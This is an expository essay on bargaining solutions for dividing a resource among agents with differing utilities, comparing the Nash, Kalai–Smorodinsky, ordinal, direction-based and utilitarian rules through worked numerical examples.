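Exponents of 1 and 1/2 give shares of 2/3 and 1/3. With three agents and exponents of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the power form is right, one question about gambles is enough to find an agent's exponent. Suppose an agent would trade a certain half of the hour only for at least an 80 percent chance of the whole hour. Then 0.5^a = 0.8, so a is about 0.32. Against a risk-neutral agent, it gets 0.32/1.32, or about 24 percent of the hour.

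The formula assumes that no exponent is above 1, or that the agents can't agree to gamble. Zhang and Zhang pair an agent whose utility is its share of a cake with a risk-loving agent whose utility is the square of its share, and calculate shares of 1/3 and 2/3, as the formula predicts. But if they can gamble, both agents would rather toss a coin for the whole cake, because the first agent's expected utility would rise from 0.33 to 0.50 and the second's from 0.44 to 0.50. The coin toss is then the Nash solution, and the risk-loving agent loses its advantage. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, note that two risk-loving agents also end up tossing a coin for everything, however risk-loving they are.

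### Powers and bargaining weights

Taking the square root of an agent's surplus has the same effect as halving its bargaining weight (the exponent on its surplus). More generally, raising a surplus s to the power c multiplies the agent's weight w by c, because (s^c)^w = s^(cw). This holds whatever the agents are bargaining over. When they divide one unit and agent i's utility is its share raised to the power aᵢ, the shares are proportional to wᵢaᵢ, so a designer could give the square-root agent half the hour by doubling its weight.

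Other changes of shape act like a weight that varies with the size of the surplus. If φ(s) replaces s, with φ(0) = 0, the effective weight is sφ′(s)/φ(s), the percentage change in φ for a 1 percent change in s. For the square root, this is 1/2 everywhere. For φ(s) = log(1 + s), it is close to 1 when the surplus is tiny and falls to 0.72 when the surplus is 1, so this transformation reduces an agent's influence more when its surplus is larger.

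The equivalence holds when the power applies to an agent's expected surplus. Risk aversion instead curves the utility of each outcome before averaging. Suppose the hour is indivisible, so the agents can only agree on a lottery for it, and disagreement gives them nothing. Agent 2's utility is then 0 if it loses and 1 if it wins. Taking square roots leaves both numbers unchanged, so agent 2 keeps its 50 percent chance. Halving its bargaining weight would cut that chance to a third. Someone trying to tell whether an agent is cautious or just has a low weight could therefore learn more from negotiations over indivisible prizes than from any number of split hours.

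### When caution costs an agent, and when it pays

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, in bargaining over riskless outcomes, an agent does worse under the Nash solution if it becomes more risk-averse, and its opponent does better. Becoming more risk-averse means replacing a utility u₀ with φ(u₀), where φ is increasing and strictly concave (its graph bends downward). We can set φ(0) = 0. At any point, the graph of φ is then flatter than the straight line from the origin to that point, so the agent's fear of ruin is greater at every share. Taking the square root of a linear utility, for example, exactly doubles it. The Nash solution equalizes the two agents' fears of ruin, so the agent that has become more risk-averse must accept a smaller share.

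Rausser and Simon show that this result is more fragile than it looks. It assumes that one agent is more risk-averse than the other over every possible gamble, but the gambles that matter are those with bad outcomes, above all the failure of the talks. For example, suppose an agent's utility is its share y up to 0.4, and 0.4 × (1 + log(y/0.4)) above that. This agent is more averse than the square-root agent to any gamble between shares above 0.4. Yet against a risk-neutral opponent it gets 0.465 of the hour, while the square-root agent gets 0.333. It does better because it is risk-neutral over small shares, which makes it more willing to risk ending up with nothing. Rausser and Simon prove that, however small the range of bad outcomes left out of the comparison, an agent can be more risk-averse over everything outside that range and still be a tougher bargainer against every opponent.

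The result can also reverse when agreements are risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave an agent worse off than if it had refused. A more risk-averse agent then needs better terms to accept the risk. For games where the disagreement outcome is certain, the paper characterizes when risk aversion helps an agent, hurts it or makes no difference.

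The computing hour can illustrate all three cases. Suppose again that the hour is indivisible, but that without agreement each agent gets a quarter hour on a slower machine, which is as useful to it as a quarter hour on the original machine. If agent 2 wins the lottery with probability r, the Nash product is (1 − r − d₁)(r − d₂), which peaks at r = (1 − d₁ + d₂)/2. Two risk-neutral agents have d₁ = d₂ = 0.25 and agree on even odds. If agent 2 instead has square-root utility, it values its certain quarter hour at √0.25 = 0.5, so its chance of winning rises to 62.5 percent.

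| What the agents divide | Without agreement | Agent 2 gets, if risk-neutral | Agent 2 gets, with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divisible hour | Nothing | 1/2 of the hour | 1/3 of the hour |
| An indivisible hour, by lottery | Nothing | 1/2 chance | 1/2 chance |
| An indivisible hour, by lottery | A quarter hour each | 1/2 chance | 5/8 chance |

Agent 1 is risk-neutral throughout. In the last case, caution helps agent 2 because it makes refusing more attractive compared with the gamble.

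Risk aversion also reduces an agent's share less when the agents negotiate in stages. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* analyses a division over several rounds, where the agents' winnings so far set the disagreement point for the next round. The more risk-averse player still can't get more than half. But if the risk-neutral and square-root agents divide the hour one half hour at a time, agent 2's total rises from 0.333 to 0.393, because it keeps its share of the first half hour even if they fail to agree on the second. This is the same effect that makes Nash-MTL insensitive to the shape of each task's loss.

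Changing the model of negotiation can reverse the result too. Osborne studied a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in without knowing exactly what kind of opponent it faces. In this contest, when one player becomes more risk-averse, the opponent can end up worse off, and a player may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky comparison

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the same division between a risk-neutral agent and a square-root agent. The Nash solution gives the risk-neutral agent 2/3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the risk-neutral agent's share x satisfies x = √(1 − x), so x² + x − 1 = 0 and x = 0.618.

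Garrido-Merchán explains the difference by saying that the Nash solution is scale-invariant, "which means it cannot see how risk averse anyone is", and that Kalai–Smorodinsky gives up this invariance. The example contradicts the quoted claim. The Nash solution would give agent 1 a half if agent 2 were risk-neutral, and making agent 2 risk-averse raises that to two thirds. Scale invariance means only that replacing u with au + b doesn't affect the division. This replacement also leaves the usual measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, unchanged, because b disappears from the derivatives and a cancels from the ratio. A rule can therefore be scale-invariant and still respond to risk aversion.

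The second claim is also wrong. Garrido-Merchán's own definition of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces only the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) also treats affine invariance as a property of both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

Kalai–Smorodinsky also penalizes caution, but less heavily. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved their theorem for both solutions. If each utility runs from 0 to 1, greater risk aversion raises an agent's utility at every share in between. The old agreement then gives that agent a larger fraction of its maximum utility than the other agent gets, so it must give up some of its share. The gap between the solutions grows with caution. An agent with exponent 0.1 gets 9 percent of the hour under Nash and about 16 percent under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Steinerberger describes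 the Nash solution as generally reacting more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the greatest distance between the two solutions is about 0.37, which occurs when Nash gives the players utilities of 0.5 and 1 and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives both 2/3.

### Is it fair to penalize caution?

An agent may be cautious because ending up with nothing would hurt it badly. Giving it less for that reason looks unfair, especially when a program makes the division and no one has threatened to walk away.

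One reply is that the Nash solution was never meant as a standard of fairness. *Fair Bargains* notes that several textbooks interpret Nash's axioms as properties of a fair arbitrator's choices, and quotes Binmore's complaint that such interpretations mistake Nash's motives. It also finds independence of irrelevant alternatives hard to defend as a requirement of fair arbitration. If the solution describes what agents could get by bargaining, a program that ignored caution would give the cautious agent more than it could have won, and the other agent might prefer to negotiate directly. This reply is good when the program replaces a negotiation that could really take place, but much weaker when the program is dividing a household's food or a hospital's beds.

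Another reply is that hours are the wrong measure of what agent 2 gets. Its third of an hour has a utility of 0.577, so agent 2 values it as much as a 58 percent chance of the whole hour. The gap between that and agent 1's 0.667 is smaller than the gap between their shares of the hour. A designer who thinks agent 2 deserves half can raise its bargaining weight, which at least makes the judgement explicit. Switching to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would reduce agent 2's penalty but not remove it. Steinerberger cites some experimental evidence that people prefer divisions closer to that solution.

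Volij and Winter raise another objection, that it is odd for attitudes to risk to affect the division when the agents agree on a riskless one. Roth answered that the players face strategic risk, because neither knows what the other will do and each must consider that talks might fail. Volij and Winter reply that Nash's model does not include the probability of failure, so its effect on the outcome is dubious. The alternating-offers model meets this objection by including the risk of breakdown explicitly, but only for negotiations that carry such a risk.

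### Which choices the shape must come from

This view requires that the shape of a utility function come from choices under risk, and that the function's expected value represent those choices. Volij and Winter show why the second requirement matters, using Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which an agent values money in proportion to its amount but distorts probabilities. They prove that under this theory, changes in risk aversion don't affect the Nash division between two risk-averse agents.

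For example, suppose agent 2 values a share y received with probability p at p²y. Like the square-root agent, it would need a 71 percent chance of the whole hour to give up a certain half, because 0.71² is about 0.5. It ranks all gambles between one share and nothing as the square-root agent does, since p²y is the square of p√y. But its utility for a certain share is y, so the Nash product becomes x(1 − x) and agent 2 gets half the hour instead of a third. The lottery-based definition uses only these gambles, so it gives agent 2 a third in both cases. Alternating offers with a small risk of breakdown also give it about a third, because the indifference conditions are the same. Someone who thinks attitudes to risk should affect the division therefore has reason to rely on the agents' choices between gambles, and to use the Nash product only when the utilities satisfy expected-utility theory.

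The gambles must also include no agreement as a possible outcome. The agent that was risk-neutral below 0.4 would have looked like the weaker bargainer to anyone who had seen it choose only between larger shares.

Utilities that accurately represent risk preferences are still the wrong ones to use if the agents settle for some other reason. In the other model that Binmore and colleagues studied, agents settle because they are impatient. MIT's *Lecture 15* (2005) gives the first proposer's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the fractions of value that the two agents retain after one round of delay. With δ₁ = 0.99 and δ₂ = 0.98, agent 1 gets 0.67 as first proposer, although neither agent is risk-averse. The Nash solution gives almost the same split if agent 2's utility is the square root of its share, but here the square root represents agent 2 losing value about twice as fast.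 This is why Binmore and colleagues require utilities that reflect the agents' incentive to settle. If an engineer takes the square root of a reward to stabilize training, that square root reflects neither caution nor impatience, so on this view it should not change the division.

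## The case for using only the order of preferences

Taking the square root of a reward changes an agent's utility function but not its ranking of sure outcomes. On the ordinal view, a bargaining rule should use only that ranking, so that no order-preserving change to anyone's utility can affect the agreement.

Zhang and Zhang point out that rankings are easier to elicit than von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that rules using only rankings can be more robust. Safra and Samet (2004) argue more generally, in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*, that a solution assumes less about what utility numbers mean if it is unaffected by more kinds of transformation, so it is natural to look for one that is unaffected by all of them. With learning agents, training may have distorted each agent's utility in a different and unknown way. Nobody could then reverse the distortions,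 but the rankings may still be right.

Suppose we replace each agent's utility uᵢ with μᵢ(uᵢ) and its disagreement utility dᵢ with μᵢ(dᵢ), where μᵢ is any continuous, strictly increasing function and can differ between agents. An ordinal solution still picks the same physical agreement. The Nash solution is guaranteed to do so only when every μᵢ is a straight line.

### Shapley's impossibility for two agents

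In 1969 Lloyd Shapley proved that there is no satisfactory ordinal solution for two agents. A rule that uses only the feasible utilities and the disagreement point can be both ordinal and efficient only if it gives one agent all the gains.

The proof uses transformations that leave the bargaining problem as a whole unchanged while moving every agreement except the two extremes. In the computing-hour example, agent 1's utility is its share x, agent 2's is 1 − x, and both get 0 if they don't agree. The transformations u₁ → u₁² and u₂ → 1 − (1 − u₂)² both increase strictly from 0 to 1. After them, an agreement that gives agent 1 a share x has utilities x² and 1 − x², which still add up to 1. The frontier is therefore the same line as before, and the disagreement point is still (0, 0).

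A rule that depends only on utilities must choose the same utility pair in both problems. Suppose it chooses (0.5, 0.5). This means x = 0.5 in the original problem, but x² = 0.5 in the transformed one, so x is about 0.707. Both agents still rank the shares as before, so an ordinal rule should keep x at 0.5. The same conflict arises at every point on the line except its ends, because squaring changes every number strictly between 0 and 1.

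The transformations leave only four utility pairs in place: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Safra and Samet identify these with the only four ordinal solutions for two agents. The agents fail to agree, either agent takes everything, or each gets the most it could have hoped for, which isn't feasible. Any rule that splits the hour must therefore use some information besides the two rankings. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions use the shape of the utility functions.

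### Three or more agents

The trick doesn't work when three agents divide the hour. The frontier is the flat surface u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1, and the only increasing transformations that preserve both this surface and a disagreement point at zero leave every utility unchanged. Shapley found an ordinal solution for three agents that is also efficient and symmetric.

His construction starts from the disagreement point (a₁, a₂, a₃). It looks for utilities (x₁, x₂, x₃) that put all three of these points on the frontier:

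(a₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, a₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₂, a₃)

Exactly one such triple exists. The procedure then uses it as the new disagreement point and repeats the step. If utilities are linear and no one gets anything without agreement, the first triple is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which adds up to more than the whole hour. Repeating the step gives 1/4 each, then 3/8, then 5/16. The triples alternate between the two sides of the frontier and converge to 1/3 each.

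Every step depends only on whether some combination of utility levels is just attainable, and relabelling the levels doesn't change that. If agent 3's utility becomes the square root of its share, the procedure still gives the agent a third of the hour, whereas the Nash solution would cut its share to a fifth.

With four or more agents, more than one candidate can satisfy the corresponding conditions. Safra and Samet prove that at least one always exists. They take each agent's lowest utility among the candidates when the starting point is below the frontier, and the highest when it is above. Minima and maxima depend only on order, so the solution remains ordinal.

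Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, construct a continuum of ordinal solutions, all efficient and symmetric. They hold one agent's utility at its disagreement level and trace paths through the bargaining problems that remain for the others. The direction of each path depends on how the other agents' utilities trade off along the frontier and on a set of weights. Varying the weights produces the different solutions, so choosing an ordinal rule for three agents requires a further reason. Samet and Safra mention that Kıbrıs has proposed axioms for Shapley's version, but Zhang and Zhang judge that none of the proposed ordinal solutions has strong intuitive support.

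### Adding an agenda

Shapley's theorem does not apply to a rule that uses more information than a set of utilities and a disagreement point. *Bargaining with an agenda*, by O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), adds the order in which the agents settle issues. The feasible set grows over time, and whatever the agents have agreed so far becomes the disagreement point for the next issue.

The square-root agent gets more of the computing hour when the hour becomes available a little at a time. It got a third when the agents divided the hour all at once and 0.393 when they divided it in two halves. As the pieces become smaller, its total approaches one half, the share a risk-neutral agent would get, because the curvature of its utility function stops mattering over very small pieces. The limit is the same whether the agents use the Nash solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at each step.

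O'Neill and colleagues derive ordinality rather than assume it. The only changes of utility that their axioms require the solution to be unaffected by are positive linear ones. The other axioms are efficiency, symmetry, a form of continuity, and consistency when bargaining restarts from an interim agreement. Someone who starts with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and accepts these axioms must therefore accept that the shape of the utilities makes no difference to the solution.

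The result depends on the agenda, but not on how quickly the agents work through it. That is reasonable for annual wage talks, where the calendar sets the agenda. A program that chooses one joint plan has no such calendar, so its designer would have to invent an agenda.

### Directions and distances

Gupta and colleagues take the extra information from the decision itself. In their Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS), a mediator moves a proposed decision x step by step through the space of possible decisions. Each agent i has a cost ℓᵢ(x), the negative of its utility, and a favourite decision xᵢ* at which that cost is lowest. The mediator never sees the costs. It knows only the favourites and, at each point, the direction in which each agent would most like to move. The update is

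xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αₖ × Σᵢ ‖xₖ − xᵢ*‖ × ∇ℓᵢ(xₖ)/‖∇ℓᵢ(xₖ)‖

Here αₖ is the step size, and the last fraction is agent i's cost gradient scaled to length 1. Each agent pulls the decision in its preferred direction with a force equal to the distance from its favourite decision. Without these distances, two agents pulling in opposite directions along a line would cancel out, and the procedure would stop wherever it began.

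The mediator can get the directions by asking each agent whether it prefers a nearby decision to the current one. If the cost functions are smooth, existing algorithms can estimate the directions as accurately as needed from the answers "yes", "no" and "indifferent". This is an advantage when the agents are people or language models that can compare two proposals but cannot put a number on either.

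The invariance follows from the chain rule. If g is an increasing function with a positive slope, the gradient of g(ℓᵢ) is g′(ℓᵢ)∇ℓᵢ, which points in the same direction as ∇ℓᵢ. The lowest-cost decision also stays the same. DiBS therefore has the same inputs before and after the change, and it takes the same path if the starting point and step sizes are the same.

By the same argument, preferred directions alone cannot recover the Nash solution. Two problems can differ only in an increasing transformation of one agent's cost and still have different Nash solutions. The preferred directions are identical in both problems, so a deterministic algorithm that receives only those directions must return the same decision for both, and that decision will be wrong for at least one of them. The argument also applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

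### What the DiBS theorems establish

Gupta and colleagues assume that the decision space is convex, that all efficient decisions lie in its interior, and that the costs are convex and twice differentiable. They prove that DiBS has at least one fixed point, a decision where the pulls balance. Every fixed point is Pareto stationary, so no small step in any direction would lower everyone's cost at once. To prove convergence, they also assume strong convexity (each cost curves upwards at some minimum rate) and gradients that don't change too abruptly. They show that if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/k, the procedure approaches the set of fixed points from any starting point.

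The published proof of convergence has a gap, though the theorem may still be true. The proof needs an inequality to hold in every direction but shows this only for directions parallel and perpendicular to an agent's gradient. The inequality can fail in directions between these, as it does at the point (1, 1) for an agent with cost x₁² + 100x₂².

The same five researchers prove a weaker result for costs that need not be convex. In *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), they show that the procedure keeps returning ever closer to some Pareto stationary point, although it may not settle there.

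Gupta and colleagues also claim that DiBS satisfies several of Nash's axioms. Symmetry follows from the update treating all agents alike. They claim independence of irrelevant alternatives when there is only one fixed point, but this is weaker than it looks because DiBS depends on the agents' favourites, and their assumption about efficient decisions prevents anyone from removing a favourite. Suppose a regulation stops agent 2 from taking more than 0.8 of the computing hour. The equal split is still available and is still the Nash solution. DiBS chooses the point halfway between the agents' favourites, and agent 2's favourite now leaves agent 1 with 0.2 instead of nothing, so agent 1's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

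DiBS also ignores the disagreement point, so an agent can end up worse off than if it had refused. Suppose two agents choose a point x between 0 and 1, with costs x² and (x − 1)², and that without an agreement agent 1's cost is above 0.64 and agent 2's is 0.1. DiBS chooses x = 1/2, where agent 2's cost is 0.25, so agent 2 would do better to refuse, even though other points, such as x = 0.8, would leave both agents better off than disagreement. This may not matter to an operator who can impose a decision, but a prediction of what agents would accept should leave each of them at least as well off as refusing, and DiBS doesn't guarantee that.

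Murthy and colleagues change the method further for neural networks. They treat each task as an agent that bargains over a small update to the network, as Nash-MTL does. At the start of each update, every task's favourite lies at the same distance, on the edge of the permitted region, so the distances don't distinguish the tasks. The one-step version therefore scales each gradient to length 1 and adds them up. Gupta and colleagues had rejected this rule because it can stop wherever it starts.

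### The squared-cost example and a change of coordinates

In Gupta and colleagues' example, two agents choose a point x between 0 and 1. Their costs are x² and (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they don't agree. All three rules choose x = 1/2. Under DiBS, agent 1 pulls towards 0 with force x and agent 2 pulls towards 1 with force 1 − x, so the net pull towards 1 is 1 − 2x. Starting from 0.8 with a step size of 0.25, the decision moves to 0.65, then to 0.575, and continues towards 0.5.

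Now square agent 1's cost, so that it becomes x⁴. The Nash solution maximizes

(1 − x⁴) × (1 − (1 − x)²)

which peaks at about x = 0.596. Kalai–Smorodinsky sets the two factors equal, because each agent's largest possible surplus is 1. That gives x⁴ = (1 − x)², or x² = 1 − x, and so x is about 0.618. Agent 1 still wants to move towards 0 from every point, and its favourite is still 0. DiBS stays at 1/2.

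But the mediator could also describe the same decision using y = x² instead of x. If x is a vehicle's speed as a fraction of its top speed, for example, then y is its kinetic energy as a fraction of the maximum. Agent 1 still wants the lowest value and agent 2 the highest, so their favourites are y = 0 and y = 1. DiBS chooses y = 1/2, which means x is about 0.707. Under the original cost functions, agent 1's cost doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, while agent 2's falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

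| Rule | Original costs, decision recorded as x | Agent 1's cost squared | Original costs, decision recorded as y = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | x = 0.50 | x = 0.596 | x = 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | x = 0.50 | x = 0.618 | x = 0.50 |
| DiBS | x = 0.50 | x = 0.50 | x = 0.707 |

The number 0.707 also appeared in Shapley's proof, for the same reason. Squaring maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, preserves both agents' rankings and moves every point in between. A rule that ignored both the utility numbers and the coordinates of the decision could therefore choose only an endpoint, one agent's favourite. DiBS avoids this by using the coordinates, so its result depends on how the decision is described instead of how the agents' utilities are represented.

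With more than one decision variable, even changing the unit of one variable can change the decision DiBS reaches. Suppose a buyer and a seller must agree on a price p, in dollars, and a delivery delay t, in days. The buyer wants both to be 0 and has a cost of p² + 4t². The seller wants both to be 1 and has a cost of 4(p − 1)² + (t − 1)². With two agents, DiBS stops at the efficient decision that is equally far from each agent's favourite, which here is a price of $0.80 and a delay of 0.20 days. If the mediator records the price in dimes, differences in price dominate the distances, and the result becomes about $0.50 and 0.06 days. The buyer's cost falls from 0.80 to 0.27 and the seller's rises from 0.80 to 1.87, although neither the goods nor the agents' preferences have changed. The Nash solution would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on distances between decisions.

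Gupta and colleagues defend reasoning in the decision space because all agents share it, whereas each agent's cost may be distorted in its own way. The defence has some force, since an agent can't gain from DiBS by reporting a more steeply curved version of its cost, and physical locations have an obvious measure of distance. But a shared coordinate isn't necessarily neutral, as the buyer and seller example shows. Choosing a distance measure is even harder for a neural network, where two very different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. DiBS is most convincing when people can agree on how to measure distance before they know whom the choice will favour.

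### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation*, by Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), studies how a designer can choose one policy for several agents that share an environment but have their own reward functions. The agents can't rank the policies one by one, as voters rank candidates in an ordinary election, because a policy may choose its actions at random, which makes the number of possible policies infinite.

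Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, either as a long-run average or with later steps counting for less. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. An agent's expected return is the sum of its rewards weighted by these frequencies. An agent's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies that the agent likes no better. A rank of 0.8 means that the agent likes the policy at least as much as 80 percent of all policies by volume.

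Voting rules can then use these ranks. Borda count, which normally awards points for each candidate ranked lower, becomes the sum of the agents' ranks. Max-quantile fairness makes the lowest rank as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, for every agent. Their proof uses the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity, since any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, by Grünbaum's inequality. That policy does not depend on anyone's preferences, so the algorithm searches for one with a higher guarantee.

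The case for using only the order of preferences starts from the objection that adding up rewards gives different answers when someone rescales one agent's rewards. This objection alone is not a reason to abandon the Nash product, which is also unaffected by such rescaling when its disagreement utility is correct. Volumes have the further advantage of not needing a disagreement point.

But volumes depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose there is one state and two actions, A and B. Agent 1 wants A and agent 2 wants B. If a policy chooses A with probability p, the policy's rank is p for agent 1 and 1 − p for agent 2. Max-quantile fairness sets p = 1/2.

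Now suppose the designer lists B twice, as two actions with the same effect. The polytope becomes a triangle. Policies that choose A with probability at least p fill a fraction (1 − p)² of its area. That fraction is now agent 2's rank, and agent 1's rank is 1 − (1 − p)². The two ranks are equal when (1 − p)² = 1/2, so the probability of A falls to about 0.29. With ten copies of B, it falls to about 0.07. Both agents still have a rank of 50 percent, but the percentage is taken over a different set of policies. If each agent gets zero reward from the action it doesn't want, and zero if they don't agree, the Nash solution would choose A half the time however many times B is listed.

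Real action lists contain such near-duplicates. A robot may have six ways to turn left and one way to stop only because of how an engineer wrote its controller. The volume method therefore has the same problem as DiBS. Both avoid utility numbers by measuring a property of the available decisions, and the result depends on how someone describes those decisions.

### The objection about risk

Defenders of cardinal utility object that an ordinal rule discards information it should use. DiBS gives the square-root agent half the computing hour, the same share it would give a risk-neutral agent. If attitudes to risk should affect the division, the invariance that makes DiBS attractive is a defect.

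Zhang and Zhang accept part of this objection but still propose an ordinal solution. Each agent lists its demands as logical statements and ranks them by how firmly it would defend them. In one example, a husband wants a new car and a domestic holiday, while his wife wants an overseas holiday, a new kitchen and no loan. Both accept that they can take only one holiday and that a car plus an overseas trip would require a loan. These logical links show which demands conflict, information that a ranking of outcomes alone lacks. They also make the method better suited to lists of separate issues than to dividing an hour.

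The objection applies less to Policy Aggregation than its ordinal language suggests. Its policies include random ones, so an agent that ranks all of them also ranks gambles. For example, a single choice might be between giving the whole hour to agent 1, splitting it equally and giving it all to agent 2. If both agents are risk-neutral, max-quantile fairness gives each an expected half hour. If agent 2 instead has square-root utility, its reward for the equal split rises from 0.5 to 0.71, which changes its ranking of the random policies. The rule then gives the whole hour to agent 1 with a probability of about 9 percent and otherwise splits it equally, so agent 2's expected share falls to about 0.455.

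The method therefore penalizes caution, although less than the Nash solution does when the hour is divisible. Applying an increasing transformation to an agent's expected return does not change the allocation, but applying one to the individual rewards that make up the return can. This suits someone who wants attitudes to risk to count, but an engineer who took the square root of a reward to stabilize training would still change the allocation.

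## The case that utilities must be compared between agents

The Nash solution depends on the shape of each agent's utility function, which ordinal rules ignore, but not on its unit. Without a common unit, no rule can reflect the fact that one agent has more to gain or lose than another. On the view examined here, that difference often matters more than anything else about a division, so scale invariance is a defect.

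### A vital stake and a trivial one

Suppose agent 1 wants the computing hour to plan emergency operations for a hospital, and agent 2 wants it to sort holiday photographs. Each agent's utility is proportional to its share of the hour, and neither gets anything without agreement. Suppose everyone involved accepts that the hour matters 1,000 times as much for the hospital as for the photographs. If x is agent 1's share, then on a common scale u₁ = 1000x and u₂ = 1 − x.

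The Nash product is 1000x(1 − x), which still peaks at x = 1/2, so the photographs get half an hour. The agents' choices between gambles wouldn't reveal the factor of 1,000, because both agents are indifferent between a certain half hour and a 50 percent chance of the whole hour. If the hospital's need did affect its choices between gambles, it would probably make the hospital more cautious, and the Nash solution would then give the hospital less than half the hour.

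Rules that compare utilities give very different answers, and they also disagree with each other.

| Rule | What it needs | Hospital's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | No common scale | 1/2 |
| Largest sum of utilities | A common unit | The whole hour |
| Equal gains | A common unit | 1/1001, or under four seconds |
| Highest minimum utility, with the hospital starting at −1,000 and the photographs at 0 | A common unit and a common zero | The whole hour |
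| Largest sum after scaling each utility from 0 to 1 | A best and a worst outcome for each agent | Every split ties |

### The sum and its weights

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. Suppose a group's choices between gambles fit expected-utility theory, and the group prefers one gamble to another whenever all its members do. Harsanyi's theorem shows that the group then maximizes a weighted sum of its members' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so anyone arguing for the unweighted sum must also show that the utilities already share a unit.

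The weights matter because they can describe nearly any reasonable rule. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a domestic robot, who must agree on one policy for a machine. If the machine can choose at random between policies, the feasible pairs of expected utilities form a convex polygon. Every efficient point lies on the polygon's outer edge, where a line can touch the polygon without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights. Every efficient policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the two parties' utilities, and the parties can bargain over the weights.

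This also applies to the Nash solution, which weights each agent's utility by one divided by that agent's surplus. In the hospital example the surpluses are 500 and 0.5, so the photographs' utility gets 1,000 times the hospital's weight, which exactly cancels the difference in stakes. A critic can therefore say that the Nash solution also sets an exchange rate between the agents, without considering what either of them needs.

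Critch also shows that fixed weights can be inefficient if the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose one party thinks demand for the machine's services will be high with probability 0.9, the other thinks 0.1, and they start with equal weights. If demand turns out to be high, an efficient policy shifts the weights to nine to one in the first party's favour. Both parties can accept this in advance, because each expects its own forecast to be right. But this means an exchange rate between utilities may not last, even if the parties agree on it.

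### Equal gains

Ehud Kalai's 1977 egalitarian rule gives both agents the largest equal surplus possible. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, distinguish it from a maximin rule, which chooses the efficient agreement with the highest minimum surplus. The two differ only when one agent could get more than the equal surplus without the other getting less. If one agent can get at most 60 and the other at most 30, and a single agreement can give both their maximum, Kalai's rule gives them 30 each, while the maximin rule gives them 60 and 30.

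Both rules compare only the agents' gains, so they need a common unit but no common zero. This is why equal gains can look perverse in the hospital example. A few seconds of computing time help the hospital as much as the rest of the hour helps the photographs, so the equal-gains rule gives the hospital only those few seconds. Someone who wants to help whoever is worst off must compare the agents' final utilities instead, which also requires a common zero.

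One clear advantage of comparing utilities is that it can prevent agents from losing when they gain options. Suppose two agents can each get 0.75, or either can get 1 while the other gets nothing, or they can draw lots between these agreements. The Nash solution is 0.75 each. Then an agreement worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.7 to agent 2 becomes available. The product of its utilities is 0.7, against 0.5625 for the old agreement, so the Nash solution moves there and agent 2 loses. Kalai's rule instead raises both agents to about 0.77, using a lottery between the new agreement and the one that gives agent 2 everything. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also avoids agent 2's loss here, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai's rule satisfies that axiom and guarantees that extra options never hurt anyone, but its solution depends on the agents' units.

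### Scaling every utility from 0 to 1

A third approach is to try to compare utilities using only the agents' own choices. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, scale each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then add the scaled utilities across agents. Tripling an agent's original numbers doesn't change its scaled ones, so this rule, like the Nash solution, doesn't depend on units. The theorem that leaves only products doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule uses each agent's best and worst outcomes as well as the two outcomes being compared.

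Dhillon and Mertens derive the rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. Arrow's form of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. But an agent's ranking of A above B doesn't show how strongly it prefers A. Measuring that requires comparing A and B with other outcomes. Dhillon and Mertens therefore drop the part of the axiom that prevents the group from responding to strength of preference.

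The drawback is that an outcome nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose two agents must choose a day for maintenance on their shared computer. Agent 1 prefers Monday and agent 2 prefers Friday. Someone then adds the option of doing the work on Wednesday without a backup, which would be disastrous for agent 1 but would make no difference to agent 2.

| Option | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Scaled sum, first three options | Scaled sum, all four options |
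|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday | 6 | 6 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| Friday | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Wednesday, no backup | −90 | 6 | – | 0.60 |

Putting the disaster at the bottom of agent 1's scale moves the choice from Wednesday to Friday, because the gap between agent 1's favourite and least favourite days shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and agent 2's preference then decides. If failing to agree is worth 0 to each agent, the Nash solution is Wednesday in both cases.

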